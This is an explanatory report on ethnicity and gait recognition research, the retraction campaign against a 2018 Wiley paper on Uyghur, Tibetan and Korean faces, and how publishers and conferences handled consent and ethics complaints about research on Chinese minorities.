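# Ethnicity recognition research, retraction campaigns and ethics rules at machine learning conferences

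## What ethnicity and gait recognition do, and how research on them is published

Ethnicity recognition software assigns a person to an ethnic group from an image, usually of the face. It belongs to biometrics, the automatic measurement of people's bodies and behaviour, and few people outside that field noticed it until 2019. That year, researchers and human-rights campaigners began to demand the retraction of published papers on the subject, especially those on recognising Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of far western China. In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) began requiring authors to discuss the social effects of their work, and it and other conferences adopted further ethics rules. Gait recognition, a related technique, identifies people by the way they walk, and its developers recommend it for some of the same police work as ethnicity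 recognition.

### From a photograph to an ethnic group

*Learned Features are better for Ethnicity Classification* (Anwar and Ul Islam, 2017) describes a typical system. It used 13,394 photographs, each labelled Asian, Black or White, from ten face databases. For every photograph, software located 68 points around the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth, shifted and rotated the image until those points lined up with a reference face, and cropped it to a small square. A neural network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million photographs to tell 2,622 people apart then turned each square into a list of 4,096 numbers, called features. A support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, found the boundary that best separated one group's lists from another's. To classify a new photograph, the system repeats the same image processing and predicts the group from the side of the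 boundary on which the photograph's features fall.

Anwar and Ul Islam trained the classifier on nine databases and tested it on the tenth, repeating this ten times. They reported average accuracies between 98% and just under 100% for the three groups. They listed surveillance and defence among its uses, and proposed distinguishing more similar groups, such as Koreans and Chinese, as a next step.

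Face recognition compares two face images and scores how likely they are to show the same person. The comparison can be one-to-one, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, or one-to-many, as when police search a database for a face from a camera. A search can only succeed if the person is in the database, whereas an ethnicity classifier puts every passer-by in a group without needing a record of them.

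The two do share technology, as the reuse of that pre-trained network shows, and the extra work needed has shrunk further since. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 publicly available models, most of them built for general work with images and text. Without retraining the models, adding a simple classifier was enough to predict gender and ethnicity from faces with "reasonably high accuracy". A team that wants an ethnicity classifier no longer has to build a specialist network.

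Similar ethnic groups are harder to tell apart, but the evidence on how much harder is uneven. In *Do They All Look the Same?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2016) reached 75% accuracy on Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces, compared with 39% for human judges and 33% for guessing. The attributes that differed most between the groups included fringes, smiling and bushy eyebrows, so such a classifier may rely on hairstyles and posing habits as much as anatomy. A survey table in *DeepEthnic* (2019) lists an earlier system that sorted Han, Uyghur and non-Chinese faces with 99% average accuracy. *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), later the target of the main retraction campaign, reported at best 78% accuracy on Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students.

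### Why laboratory accuracy misleads in the street

Laboratory tests usually give each group a sizeable share of the photographs, but a group may be a much smaller share of the people on a street. Suppose that cameras film 1,000,000 people, that 10,000 of them (1%) belong to the group the police are looking for, and that the classifier is right 95% of the time for members and non-members alike. It flags 9,500 members, but it also flags 49,500 (5%) of the other 990,000 people. Of the 59,000 alarms, about 16% are correct.

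If p is the group's share of the crowd and a is the classifier's accuracy, the share of alarms that are correct is pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)). When the group makes up 1% of the crowd, even a classifier with 99% accuracy gives alarms that are correct only 50% of the time. In a town where half the people belong to the group, a classifier with 95% accuracy gives alarms that are correct 95% of the time. The same software can therefore give mostly correct alarms in Xinjiang and mostly false ones in a city far away.

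Software with a hit rate of 16% can still be useful to the police. It narrows a million people to 59,000, among whom members of the group are sixteen times as common as in the crowd, and officers who think a mistaken stop matters little may be content with that. The calculation also leaves out the harm done when a correct alarm reports someone to the police for being Uyghur.

The example also holds accuracy fixed, which is generous to the system. Anwar and Ul Islam's system made more mistakes when faces were lit from below, and street cameras record in worse conditions.

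### From a walk to an identity

*A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) divides gait recognition into five steps. First, a camera records people walking. Second, software picks out one walker and follows them from frame to frame. Third, it removes the background and the texture of the clothes, which usually leaves a sequence of silhouettes (black-and-white outlines of the body) or skeletons (stick figures that mark the joints). Fourth, a neural network condenses the sequence into a template, a compact list of numbers that should be nearly the same whenever the same person walks past. Fifth, the software compares the template with a gallery, the stored templates of known people, and ranks the gallery by similarity.

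Gait recognition is usually scored by rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches that rank the right person first. Shen and colleagues report a best score of 98.3% on indoor recordings of more than 10,000 people. The best methods passed 70% on outdoor recordings of more than 20,000 people. This gap has persisted through several generations of software. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still describes leading methods that do well indoors and lose much of their accuracy outdoors.

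Gait recognition loses the most accuracy when people change clothes or walk in the dark. *DepthGait* (2025) compiles results in which one of the strongest silhouette methods finds the right person in 86.5% of searches under normal conditions, 49.2% after a change of clothes and 28.0% at night. Gait recognition is supposed to handle clothing changes better than person re-identification, which matches images of the same person across different cameras mostly by body and clothing. Accuracy is improving quickly, though. *MHRGait* (2026) adds joint-movement data to the same silhouette method and gains 28.4 percentage points at night. Added to the earlier 28.0%, that gain would still leave more than four in ten searches wrong. None of the models tested for *GaitFace* (2026) performed satisfactorily at long range, the setting for which developers most often promote gait recognition.

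Rank-1 tests also normally assume that the person is in the gallery. A search for a stranger still produces a top-ranked name. Shen and colleagues count detecting whether a walker is on file at all among the less studied problems. False alarms in a real street would depend on how well a system does this.

### How the research reaches print

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which in most other sciences are places for talks and early results. Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed date. Program chairs, the senior researchers who select papers for one year's conference, recruit other researchers to review each submission, then accept or reject it based on their reports. This peer review takes a few months. Accepted papers appear in the proceedings, which the conference puts online itself or leaves to a publisher such as Springer Nature or the IEEE (Institute of Electrical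 and Electronics Engineers). Journals take submissions all year, allow several rounds of revision, and have an editor-in-chief who typically stays for years. Program chairs move on after their conference, so a complaint about an old conference paper tends to end up with the publisher.

Research on Uyghur faces has appeared in both conference proceedings and journals. In 2019 the magazine Coda Story found that the IEEE had published a Xinjiang University paper, presented at a conference in Singapore, on a face database of at least 800 Uyghur and Kazakh "volunteers". Springer Nature published the 2016 proceedings of a Chinese biometrics conference, which included a paper on telling Uyghurs from Han Chinese. The 2018 study of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students appeared in a Wiley journal.

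Reviewers traditionally judged whether a paper was new and correct, and gave little attention to its consequences. Conference rules that began in 2020 introduced the broader impact statement, a section on the work's possible good and bad effects on society, and the paper checklist, a list of questions on ethics, impact and reproducibility. A technical reviewer can flag a submission for ethics review by people with ethical, legal or social expertise. The chairs may then offer conditional acceptance, which takes effect only if the authors make the required changes.

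An older safeguard is the university ethics board (in the United States, the institutional review board), which must approve research on people before it starts. Its central requirement is informed consent, which is agreement by a subject who knows what the data are for and is free to refuse. Boards in many countries consider photographs that are already public outside their scope, so a team that gathers faces from the web may never need a board's approval. When missing consent comes to light later, the creators sometimes withdraw the dataset by taking it offline or disowning it, but copies may still circulate.

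### Corrections, expressions of concern and retractions

After a paper is published, its editor can issue three main kinds of notice. Most large publishers follow the guidance of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers. COPE is not a regulator, as its executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, says in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026). The criteria below follow the summary of COPE's 2025 rules in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*.

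| Notice | Grounds | Effect on the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error that leaves the conclusions standing and involves no misconduct | It remains valid in corrected form |
| Expression of concern | Serious and credible doubts without conclusive evidence, for instance while an investigation is under way or after an institution has declined to hold one | It remains in the literature with a warning |
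| Retraction | Clear evidence of unreliable findings or of misconduct, which includes unethical research | It remains online with a label, and readers should no longer rely on it |

An expression of concern is often an interim notice. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE now recommends one whenever a credible complaint will take several months to resolve. It may be followed by a correction, a retraction or a finding that the paper needs no change, or it may stay in place permanently.

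The editor decides whether to retract a paper and need not wait for a university to finish its inquiry. According to COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), the purpose is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". The previous version (COPE 2020), which applied during most of the disputes over ethnicity recognition, had a similar list of grounds. It included "unethical research" and the use of data without authorisation, but not harmful use by third parties. An editor could stretch "unethical research" to cover such use, but a complaint about a missing consent form fits the rules far more easily than one about what the police might do with the software. This partly explains why so much of the argument after 2019 was about consent and ethics approval.

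### Xinjiang

Critics were thinking of police use in Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live. The BBC's *Australia's Curtin University wants 'unethical' AI study retracted* reported in 2021 that human rights groups believe China has detained more than one million Uyghurs there and sentenced hundreds of thousands to prison. China denies mistreating Uyghurs and describes the detention sites as training centres for countering extremism and terrorism.

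Researchers at China's Ministry of Public Security wrote in a conference paper, quoted by Coda Story, that the region "began to collect various biometric information including iris" in 2017. Coda Story also describes mass DNA collection and face recognition cameras in mosques, and reports that refusing an iris scan could lead to detention.

These conditions affect whether people can consent to research. When researchers surveyed Uyghurs by questionnaire and declared that every participant had given written informed consent, the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, objected that no Uyghur in Xinjiang could have decided freely in 2021. In its article, *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal*, the group added that answers given under such surveillance would be unreliable anyway. If the argument is right, a signed consent form from Xinjiang proves very little. The argument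 is weaker for Uyghurs elsewhere in China, including the students in the Wiley paper, whose photographs came from a university in the north-east.

### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- 2 August 2018: Wiley publishes *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* online.
- August 2018: The Chinese Conference on Biometric Recognition meets in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, with American researchers among the keynote speakers.
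- May 2019: Os Keyes, a doctoral student, posts the Wiley paper's abstract on Twitter, and the post spreads widely.
- November 2019: Wiley defends the paper as being about a technology and not about any application of it, according to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*.
- 11 December 2019: COPE publishes the second version of its retraction guidelines.
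- 2020: NeurIPS introduces the broader impact statement.
- August 2020: Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted* (2020) reports one retraction, with dozens of other papers under scrutiny.
- September 2020: Wiley issues an expression of concern about the data in its paper, as Reuters reporter Kirsty Needham later recounts.
- 2021: NeurIPS replaces the impact statement with the paper checklist.
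- August 2021: Curtin University in Australia finds that its co-author of the Wiley paper obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethics approval, and calls for retraction.
- 2021: IPVM reports that the IEEE has retracted a separate study that used the same face database.
- December 2021: *Human Genetics* retracts a paper on DNA from nearly 38,000 men in China, the subject of The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities* (2021).
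- 18 January 2022: Wiley removes Curtin's name from the paper through a notice that bears the paper's own title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022).
- August 2023: A journal retracts a study of Uyghur residents of Tumshuq, Xinjiang, for lack of proper ethical approval, according to Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted*.
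- February 2024: *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracts a batch of papers, among them a study of blood samples from 120 Tibetans, according to a news report on an Ohio State University site.
- 20 March 2024: Wiley adds new doubts about the dates of data collection to its expression of concern, in *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024), and does not retract the paper.
- 4 September 2025: COPE publishes the third version of its retraction guidelines, alongside new separate guidance on expressions of concern.
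- July 2026: COPE introduces a new Code of Conduct and a set of Core Principles for its members.

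## The campaign against the Wiley paper on Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces

The best-documented dispute over ethnicity recognition concerns *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, which Wiley published in *WIREs Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2018. Critics mainly objected that police could use such work against Uyghurs, but Wiley's formal notices deal almost entirely with when the authors took their photographs and which university approved the research.

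### The study

Four academics in China and Wanquan Liu, an associate professor of computing at Curtin University in Perth, Australia, wrote the paper. With money from Chinese government foundations, the team took more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University, a university for ethnic minorities in north-east China. The students were 18 to 22 years old, a hundred each Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean, and they faced the camera in near-ideal lighting.

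The authors began with sparse sensing, a face recognition method that rebuilds a new face as a weighted mix of stored faces and checks which stored faces contribute most. It failed when they applied it to whole faces to tell ethnic groups apart. They suspected that the differences between groups show only in parts of the face. To find those parts, they used software to mark landmarks on each face and treated the distance between every pair of landmarks as a possible measurement. Sixty landmarks would give 1,770 distances. A selection algorithm then kept the distances that best separated the groups and were least redundant with one another.

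The authors used those distances to choose three T-shaped regions of the face. The best one, which covers the eyes, nose and mouth, produced the 78% accuracy mentioned earlier, compared with 33% for guessing. The authors also tested whether the regions could help recognise individuals, using a standard collection of faces from the Olivetti Research Laboratory, and found them unsuitable.

The system would be of limited use to police, since it mislabelled more than one student in five even under good lighting. The 300 students also included no Han Chinese, so the 78% accuracy does not measure how well the system could distinguish Uyghurs from the Han majority, which is what police in most Chinese cities would want it to do. However, a surveillance company could retrain the method on other faces. James Leibold, a scholar of ethnicity in China at La Trobe University in Australia, told Coda Story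 that there was a "significant possibility" of harm to minorities because Chinese police already practised racial profiling so widely.

The authors said little about the purpose of the work. They suggested that it might help anthropologists study how facial features evolved. They also saw "great application potential" for face recognition at borders, in customs checks and in public security. Press reports repeatedly quoted this second claim, which is strictly about face recognition in general. But Times Higher Education's *Chinese facial recognition scholar ‘ignored questions, went home’* (2021) reported that the authors also called racial analysis of faces a "popular topic" with potential uses in the same fields.

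### From a tweet to a request for retraction

The paper attracted little attention for ten months. At the end of May 2019, Os Keyes posted its abstract on Twitter and remarked that much recent computer vision research "COINCIDENTALLY tries to build facial recognition for Uyghur people". Users shared the post more than 500 times, and criticism spread to Reddit. Dave Churchill, a Canadian computer scientist, wrote that AI researchers kept quiet because they worried about their citations and speaking invitations.

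Witold Pedrycz, the journal's editor-in-chief, defended the paper in a statement that cited a "stringent editorial process". He acknowledged that people might put face recognition to "possible unexpected malicious purposes", which neither the editors nor Wiley supported. The word "unexpected" was hard to defend, because the press had already reported widely on the collection of biometric data in Xinjiang when the paper came out, and the authors themselves had mentioned public security. Pedrycz had a stronger case on responsibility for actual harm, since Coda Story found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had used the paper's results.

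In July 2019 *Four Corners*, an investigative programme on Australian public television, reported on Liu's work. It also covered the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), which had taken millions in funding from the Chinese state electronics group CETC. According to the Australian magazine Information Age, Human Rights Watch had linked CETC to an app that officials used to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Liu's university and UTS both began reviews.

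In Curtin University's statement *Four Corners report*, vice-chancellor Deborah Terry condemned ethnic profiling but conceded little about the research itself. She noted that the allegation relied on the titles of several publications, and that nobody had shown the university evidence that the Chinese government had used the research. Liu had told Curtin that he had informally given a Chinese team technical advice on model development and would do no more work of this kind. Terry added that a university can hardly control what others do with published findings. She set up a working group on informal research collaborations, which procedures designed for grants and contracts had missed.

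The informal help had gone on for some time. Curtin's own repository lists a 2017 paper on extracting facial features of several ethnic groups, which Liu wrote with two of the Wiley paper's co-authors and three other people.

In September 2019 four researchers, including Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at the University of Leuven in Belgium, asked Wiley to retract the 2018 paper. Moreau pursued the case for years afterwards. Accounts of their grounds differ slightly. According to the Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science*, the four objected to the likely use of the technology and did not claim that the research was wrong. The trade magazine The Bookseller, relaying a New York Times report, mentioned both the potential for abuse and the issue of consent from the people in the study. Under COPE's rules, Wiley had more basis to act on consent than on potential abuse.

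Wiley refused in November. It argued mainly that the article described a technology and no particular application. It also argued that engineers had designed face recognition mostly around white people, and that research on other faces would enrich the field. IPVM objected that the paper was about ethnicity recognition, which is a different task. The objection is sound. Adding under-represented faces to a face recognition system can reduce its mistakes on those people. The Wiley paper offered no such benefit, because its authors had found that their T-shaped regions did not work for recognising individuals.

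In December 2019 Moreau published an article in *Nature* on the use of DNA profiling against Uyghurs, and the *New York Times* reported on the research behind China's surveillance. Wiley then agreed to look at the paper again, weeks after its refusal.

### The consent form and the approval letter

The authors sent Wiley two documents in defence of their data, and Moreau later gave copies to IPVM. One was an undated, unsigned consent form that described the research as non-commercial but gave no details of its purpose. A student who read it would not have learned that the researchers meant to sort faces by ethnic group. Signed copies may exist, since research teams often keep a blank form as a specimen, but a signature on that text could show only that a student agreed to sit for photographs, not that the student knew what they were for.

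The other document was an approval letter from Dalian Minzu University, dated two months after the authors submitted their paper to Wiley. By then the team had taken and analysed the photographs and written up the results, so an ethics committee could no longer refuse permission or demand changes. The university may have approved the project earlier in some other form, but no such document has come to light.

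Some scholars of China doubted that better paperwork would have been enough. In Times Higher Education's *Publishers urged to take stronger stance on Uighur persecution* (2020), Joanne Smith Finley of Newcastle University called it "far from adequate or ethical" to ask authors whether they had obtained consent. Much like the Uyghur Human Rights Project, she argued that people in Xinjiang who fear the camps are not free to refuse. The Dalian form had a simpler problem, since even students under no pressure would not have known what they were agreeing to.

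### A dispute about dates

On 9 September 2020 Pedrycz and Wiley published an *Expression of Concern* (2020) about the paper. It addressed "possible misrepresentation of the data set", but not consent or police use.

The authors had told the journal that they collected the photographs in 2014. But images that seemed to come from the same set had appeared in a 2010 conference paper, *Ethnic Features Extraction and Recognition of Human Faces*, and in another 2018 article, whose authors gave 2012 as the year of collection. The Wiley paper's corresponding author had co-written both. The Wiley paper also seemed to share its first figure with the other 2018 article, without a citation or permission to reuse it.

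A photograph published in 2010 cannot have been taken in 2014. There could be an innocent explanation, because a team might photograph new students over several years and cite a different year in each paper. The authors could have cleared this up by telling the journal when each session took place, but they provided nothing that settled the question.

The dates also matter for consent, although Pedrycz and Wiley did not make this connection. Nobody can match an undated form to photographs that might come from 2010 or earlier, from 2012 or from 2014. Whichever year is right, the approval letter came after the photographs, probably by several years. Students who were 18 to 22 in 2010 would have been 26 to 30 when the paper appeared, long after they had left the campus.

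### Curtin's finding

Curtin's investigation ended with a letter to Moreau in August 2021. The university found that Liu had breached the Australian Code for the Responsible Conduct of Research over both informed consent and ethics approval. In the two fullest reports, IPVM quoted the letter as stating that Liu "did not gain informed consent", while Times Higher Education described a failure to provide evidence of consent or approval. The second version is more cautious, since a co-author in Perth might never have seen forms that colleagues in Dalian collected. Either version was enough for a breach, because Curtin required its staff to obtain its approval.

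In 2021 Curtin also found that Liu had committed a separate breach by claiming authorship, because he had been involved only "technically". In 2019 the university had cited the same limited role as reassurance.

The inquiry was incomplete. Chris Moran, Curtin's deputy vice-chancellor for research, wrote in an email that Liu had refused to respond to some of the allegations, had fallen ill and had then resigned. He added that the university was convening an independent panel to examine the parts on which it could reach no conclusion. Liu had started work at Sun Yat-sen University in southern China in May 2021. He did not answer IPVM's request for comment, and *Aussie uni says Chinese Uyghur study breached ethics code* (Needham, 2021) reported that he had not immediately replied to Reuters either. Little of his side of the story is therefore public beyond what Curtin passed on in 2019.

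Curtin asked Wiley to retract the paper and to remove any reference to the university. It told Times Higher Education that it had asked for a retraction "multiple times". Wiley replied that it was reviewing the matter again because of the new information.

### What Wiley did next

Wiley removed the reference to Curtin but left the paper in place. A January 2022 notice, published under the paper's title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, states that Curtin had not known Liu was involved in the research, had not approved it and did not endorse it. Liu remained an author, but without his affiliation.

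The same notice contains Wiley's only explicit statement on consent attached to the paper, which is that the authors "did receive ethics and consent approval from Dalian Minzu University". The notice does not give the letter's date. The phrase "consent approval" also blurs the difference between approving a procedure for obtaining consent, which a university can do, and giving consent, which only the students could do. The only publicly known consent form is blank.

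In March 2024 Pedrycz and Wiley revised the expression of concern after a third party sent them new information. The *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* added another early appearance of the images, in a 2012 master's thesis from Northeastern University in Shenyang. The student thanked the Wiley paper's corresponding author for guidance and included at least one similar face. This made the authors' date of 2014 even harder to believe. The revision is also slightly less sympathetic to the authors, with "been unable to provide any further information" in the 2020 version changed to "have not provided further information".

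No retraction of the paper was known by late 2026, and the most recent known notice was the 2024 correction, though only Wiley's own page for the article is authoritative. The paper therefore appears to remain in the literature under a warning, now more than six years old, that casts doubt on the date of the photographs but does not mention Curtin's finding of a breach over informed consent.

Wiley had a strong case for retraction from the documents alone, without making any judgement about policing. The one known letter of approval came too late to be a real approval, the known consent form did not state the purpose, and the authors gave a date that conflicts with several other publications. The main argument against retraction is that COPE asks for clear evidence. Dalian Minzu University had vouched for the research, and Curtin's inquiry could establish only what its own employee had done.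 Wiley has not published its reasons for stopping at a warning.

### The IEEE's decision on the same database

The IEEE reached a different result with another paper that used the Dalian photographs. According to IPVM, it retracted that paper because the face database had been deleted and the authors "did not respond on whether" they had obtained consent. The deletion meant that no one could check the results. The same is true of the Wiley paper if it relied on the same database, as IPVM reported.

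IPVM did not name the retracted paper, but Times Higher Education identified the journal as *IEEE Access*. The most likely candidate is *Interpretable Facial Semantic Extractor Based on Axiomatic Fuzzy Set* (2019, vol. 7, pp. 164294–164303), which the computer science bibliography dblp marks as withdrawn. A library catalogue record dated 28 May 2021 lists the paper, by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, as a *Notice of Retraction*. If this is the right paper, the IEEE retracted it at least two months before Curtin's letter.

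The identification rests on circumstantial evidence. The journal and date fit. Liu had also used the method, which converts measurements of a face into graded descriptions, with the Dalian group in the 2017 paper on several ethnic groups. Liu also co-wrote an earlier paper on the method, *Semantic facial descriptor extraction via Axiomatic Fuzzy Set* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2015), whose first author has the same surname and initial as the withdrawn paper's first author. The catalogue has replaced the withdrawn paper's abstract with the word "Retracted", so it does not confirm the reasons for the retraction.

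The IEEE and Wiley both lacked adequate answers from their authors about the same collection of faces. The IEEE decided to retract because it had no adequate answer on consent. Wiley accepted a late letter on consent but warned readers because questions about dates remained unanswered. The difference came from how they handled unanswered questions, as neither announced a position on whether ethnicity recognition itself was acceptable.

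### Xinjiang University's face database

The students in Dalian were studying far from Xinjiang, but XJU1, the database of Uyghur and Kazakh "volunteers" mentioned earlier, was a project of Xinjiang University. Its College of Information Science and Engineering had begun to build the database by 2017. In a paper published by the IEEE, the database's creators planned to photograph the volunteers in varied poses and lighting, the two conditions that most often cause errors in face recognition, and to test standard algorithms on the results. Chinese government science foundations also funded this work.

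Coda Story found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had used the XJU1 paper. But the doubts about consent are more serious than in the Dalian case, because the researchers were recruiting members of the two main minorities caught up in the crackdown, in the region where it was happening. The campaign still focused on the Dalian paper because it had gone viral and because its Australian co-author gave critics a second institution to complain to, one with a written research code and newspapers nearby.

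### The Chinese Conference on Biometric Recognition

The Chinese Conference on Biometric Recognition (CCBR) is China's largest academic meeting on biometrics, and Springer Nature publishes its proceedings. *Facial Ethnicity Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented at the 2016 meeting in Chengdu, reported improved ways to distinguish Uyghurs from Han Chinese. This was closer to what police would need than the Dalian study, which included no Han faces, but the 2016 paper drew much less public criticism.

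The 2018 meeting drew criticism mainly for where it took place. Two AI research bodies backed by the Chinese government organised it and chose Urumqi, where the Xinjiang University college that was building XJU1 hosted it. In the months before, Human Rights Watch had warned about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that gathered data on Xinjiang's minorities and could mark people for detention. Authorities had arrested the university's president, the Uyghur geographer Tashpolat Tiyip, in 2017. A few weeks after the conference, according to Coda Story, a court sentenced him to death.

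Some of the work presented at the Urumqi meeting was closely related to policing, though no paper dealt with recognising Uyghur faces. Researchers from Xinjiang Police College and Xinjiang University presented a way to find "harmful text information" in images connected with "extreme religion and terrorism". Coda Story noted that a police app in Xinjiang was already scanning phones for innocuous Islamic material.

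Three well-known researchers from the United States gave keynote speeches: Anil Jain, who heads the biometrics group at Michigan State University; Gang Hua, then at Microsoft; and Qiang Ji of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Jain also sat on the conference's advisory board. None of the three answered Coda Story's questions. Microsoft said it was not working with the Chinese government on any surveillance projects, and Rensselaer said its staff regularly present at international conferences.

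Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, said he would have turned down such an invitation. Darren Byler, a specialist on Xinjiang at the University of Washington, argued that by August 2018 nearly every major news outlet had reported on the camps and the forced collection of biometric data, so a leading expert should have known how the authorities were using his colleagues' research. Jain had a formal advisory role, so he is harder to defend than an ordinary guest on the grounds that keynote speakers do not endorse every paper at a meeting and that academics attend conferences in countries whose governments they dislike. In September 2019 the organisers of the next CCBR, in Zhuzhou, still listed him as a committee member.

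Springer Nature was a "technical sponsor" of the Urumqi meeting and supported its best paper award. In 2019 the company defended the CCBR as a respected technical conference and a platform for open discussion. It had left editorial oversight of proceedings largely to each conference's organisers, but in December of that year, after Moreau's article and the New York Times report, it began requiring them to ensure that papers complied with its own editorial policies. It reserved the right to reject or retract proceedings that did not comply. It also clarified that its consent requirements covered biometric as well as clinical data.

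The new rule closed a gap that had let conference papers appear under the company's name without the checks it expected of its journals. But it governed only how researchers obtain their data, so a team with properly informed volunteers could have submitted another Uyghur and Han classifier without breaking it.

### A sponsor at Imperial College London

In 2019, Imperial College London ran an open face recognition competition sponsored by DeepGlint, a Chinese AI company. On its Chinese-language website, DeepGlint advertised Uyghur recognition to police and boasted of several security projects in Xinjiang. The competition's organiser told Coda Story that he had not known about this work and would accept no more money from the company. By 9 August 2019 the organisers had removed DeepGlint as a sponsor.

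This was the quickest concession in any of these episodes, made after one press inquiry. It was probably also the easiest, since the organisers did not have to judge a paper or consult a publisher. But the competition had already taken place, and losing a sponsorship credit in London did not affect what DeepGlint sold to police in China.

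## When publishers retract, and whether they should

The Dalian photographs are only one case, and publishers have handled many more complaints about forensic genetics, the use of DNA to identify people. Most of those complaints also came from Yves Moreau, who again feared misuse by the police. Their outcomes give a better idea of which arguments persuade publishers to retract.

The two fields overlap in purpose. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons almost unchanged, so one man's profile can also help identify his male relatives. The Intercept described how police can use profiles from some of China's men to build family trees covering far more of them. Other disputed studies concerned DNA phenotyping, which predicts a person's appearance, including the face, from a DNA sample.

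### What critics asked for and what editors decided

Moreau began in 2016 by urging the European Society of Human Genetics to oppose a Kuwaiti law that required DNA profiles from citizens and visitors. Kuwait's parliament repealed the law a year later. He then found dozens of papers on the genetic profiling of Uyghurs and other minorities in China and began writing to publishers. The *Nature* news feature *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* (2024) counted 96 papers that he and a few other researchers had reported. By January 2024 publishers had retracted 12 of them, closed seven cases without action and left 74 under investigation. They retracted another 18 in February, which matches the total of 30 in Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent*.

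The table sets the best-documented of these cases beside two disputes from 2020 about software meant to recognise criminals by their faces.

| Research | Objection | Ground for the decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two studies connected with predicting faces from Uyghur DNA (*International Journal of Legal Medicine* and *Human Genetics*) | Uyghurs could not refuse to give blood | The authors' documents contained too little about the scope of the study | 21 months after the first press report |
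| DNA of almost 38,000 men in China (*Human Genetics*) | Doubtful consent and a link to serious harm | The journal could not fully verify consent | 18 months |
| DNA of Tibetans (*PLOS ONE*) | Possible involvement of security forces | Documents did not settle doubts about consent and approval | 3 months |
| Quality of life of Uyghurs (*BMC Public Health*) | Nobody in the survey was free to refuse | No appropriate ethics approval before recruitment | 4 months |
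| 18 genetics papers (*Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*) | Police involvement and coerced consent | Consent documents did not match the research | More than two and a half years |
| "Criminal tendency" in faces (*Journal of Big Data*) | Not given in the notice | The authors had not sought ethics approval | Under a year after publication |
| Book chapter on predicting criminality (Springer Nature) | Racial bias and social harm | Rejection in peer review, according to the publisher | Decided before the protest, according to the publisher |

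Editors retracted papers when authors could not document consent or approval, which is a narrower test than whether the subjects had really agreed. Fear of misuse was not the official ground for any of these decisions.

The *BMC Public Health* case shows the difference most clearly. The Uyghur Human Rights Project questioned consent and the reliability of the answers, and also pointed to an implausible result. The 1,019 Uyghurs interviewed in Tumshuq had fewer problems with depression and anxiety than a comparison group in another province, which the paper attributed partly to a culture of "cheerfulness and contentment". The editor could have retracted the paper as coerced or unreliable, but the notice cites the lack of appropriate ethics approval before recruitment began. An editor can check ethics approval against a letter, without passing judgement on the Chinese state.

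Researchers behind both studies of Uyghur DNA in the table said they had the required paperwork. One paper, quoted by For Better Science (2021), reported that participants were volunteers who had given written consent and that the ethics committee of the Institute of Forensic Science of China had approved the study. The police had in this way approved their own research, since the institute belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, whose chief forensic scientist, Li Caixia, co-wrote both studies, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *Two scientific journals retract articles involving Chinese DNA research*. But the journals objected only that the documents contained "insufficient information related to the scope of the study", as Robitzki quoted the notices. Two researchers at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands could not prove that the Uyghurs had given their DNA voluntarily,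 according to Ad Valvas' *Studies using the DNA of Uyghurs withdrawn*. The editors had in effect placed the burden of proof on the researchers.

Publishers usually keep a paper when its ethics paperwork is in order. MDPI, the publisher of the journal *Genes*, kept all seven papers that Moreau had reported there, because the authors sent ethics documents and their review boards confirmed them. One of the seven, a study of 98 people from the Hui, a Muslim minority, had co-authors employed by a forensic academy under China's Ministry of Justice. Moreau took the *Genes* decisions to COPE, which replied that it reviews how a journal handles a complaint, not the editorial decision.

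Faulty consent documents can also lead a journal to retract a paper on people who are not persecuted. In the same issue in which *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* withdrew its studies of minorities, it retracted one on Han Chinese from the eastern city of Jining, because the editors had again found that the consent documents did not match the research. A rule against research that helps to persecute minorities would hardly have applied to that paper.

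The IEEE followed the same logic in its decisions on ethnicity recognition. According to the *Nature* feature, it had no policy on informed consent until September 2020 and declined to apply the new one to older papers. It therefore issued expressions of concern about a 2010 paper on a face database of three minorities and the 2017 paper on Xinjiang University's database. It retracted the 2019 paper, the only retraction among these three papers and Wiley's, because the data were no longer accessible. It added that it could not confirm the consent of one person pictured, so consent was a weaker ground for the retraction than IPVM's account suggested.

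### How fear of misuse still matters

Consent may decide these cases, but fear of misuse largely determines which papers editors examine. Journals routinely accept a statement that participants consented and rarely ask for the forms. In these cases they asked because Moreau and journalists had warned them about the police. In December 2019, after scientists objected that China could use the work for surveillance, Springer Nature and Wiley promised to re-evaluate papers on Tibetans, Uyghurs and other minorities, as The New York Times reported in *China's Genetic Research on Ethnic Minorities Sets Off Science Backlash*.

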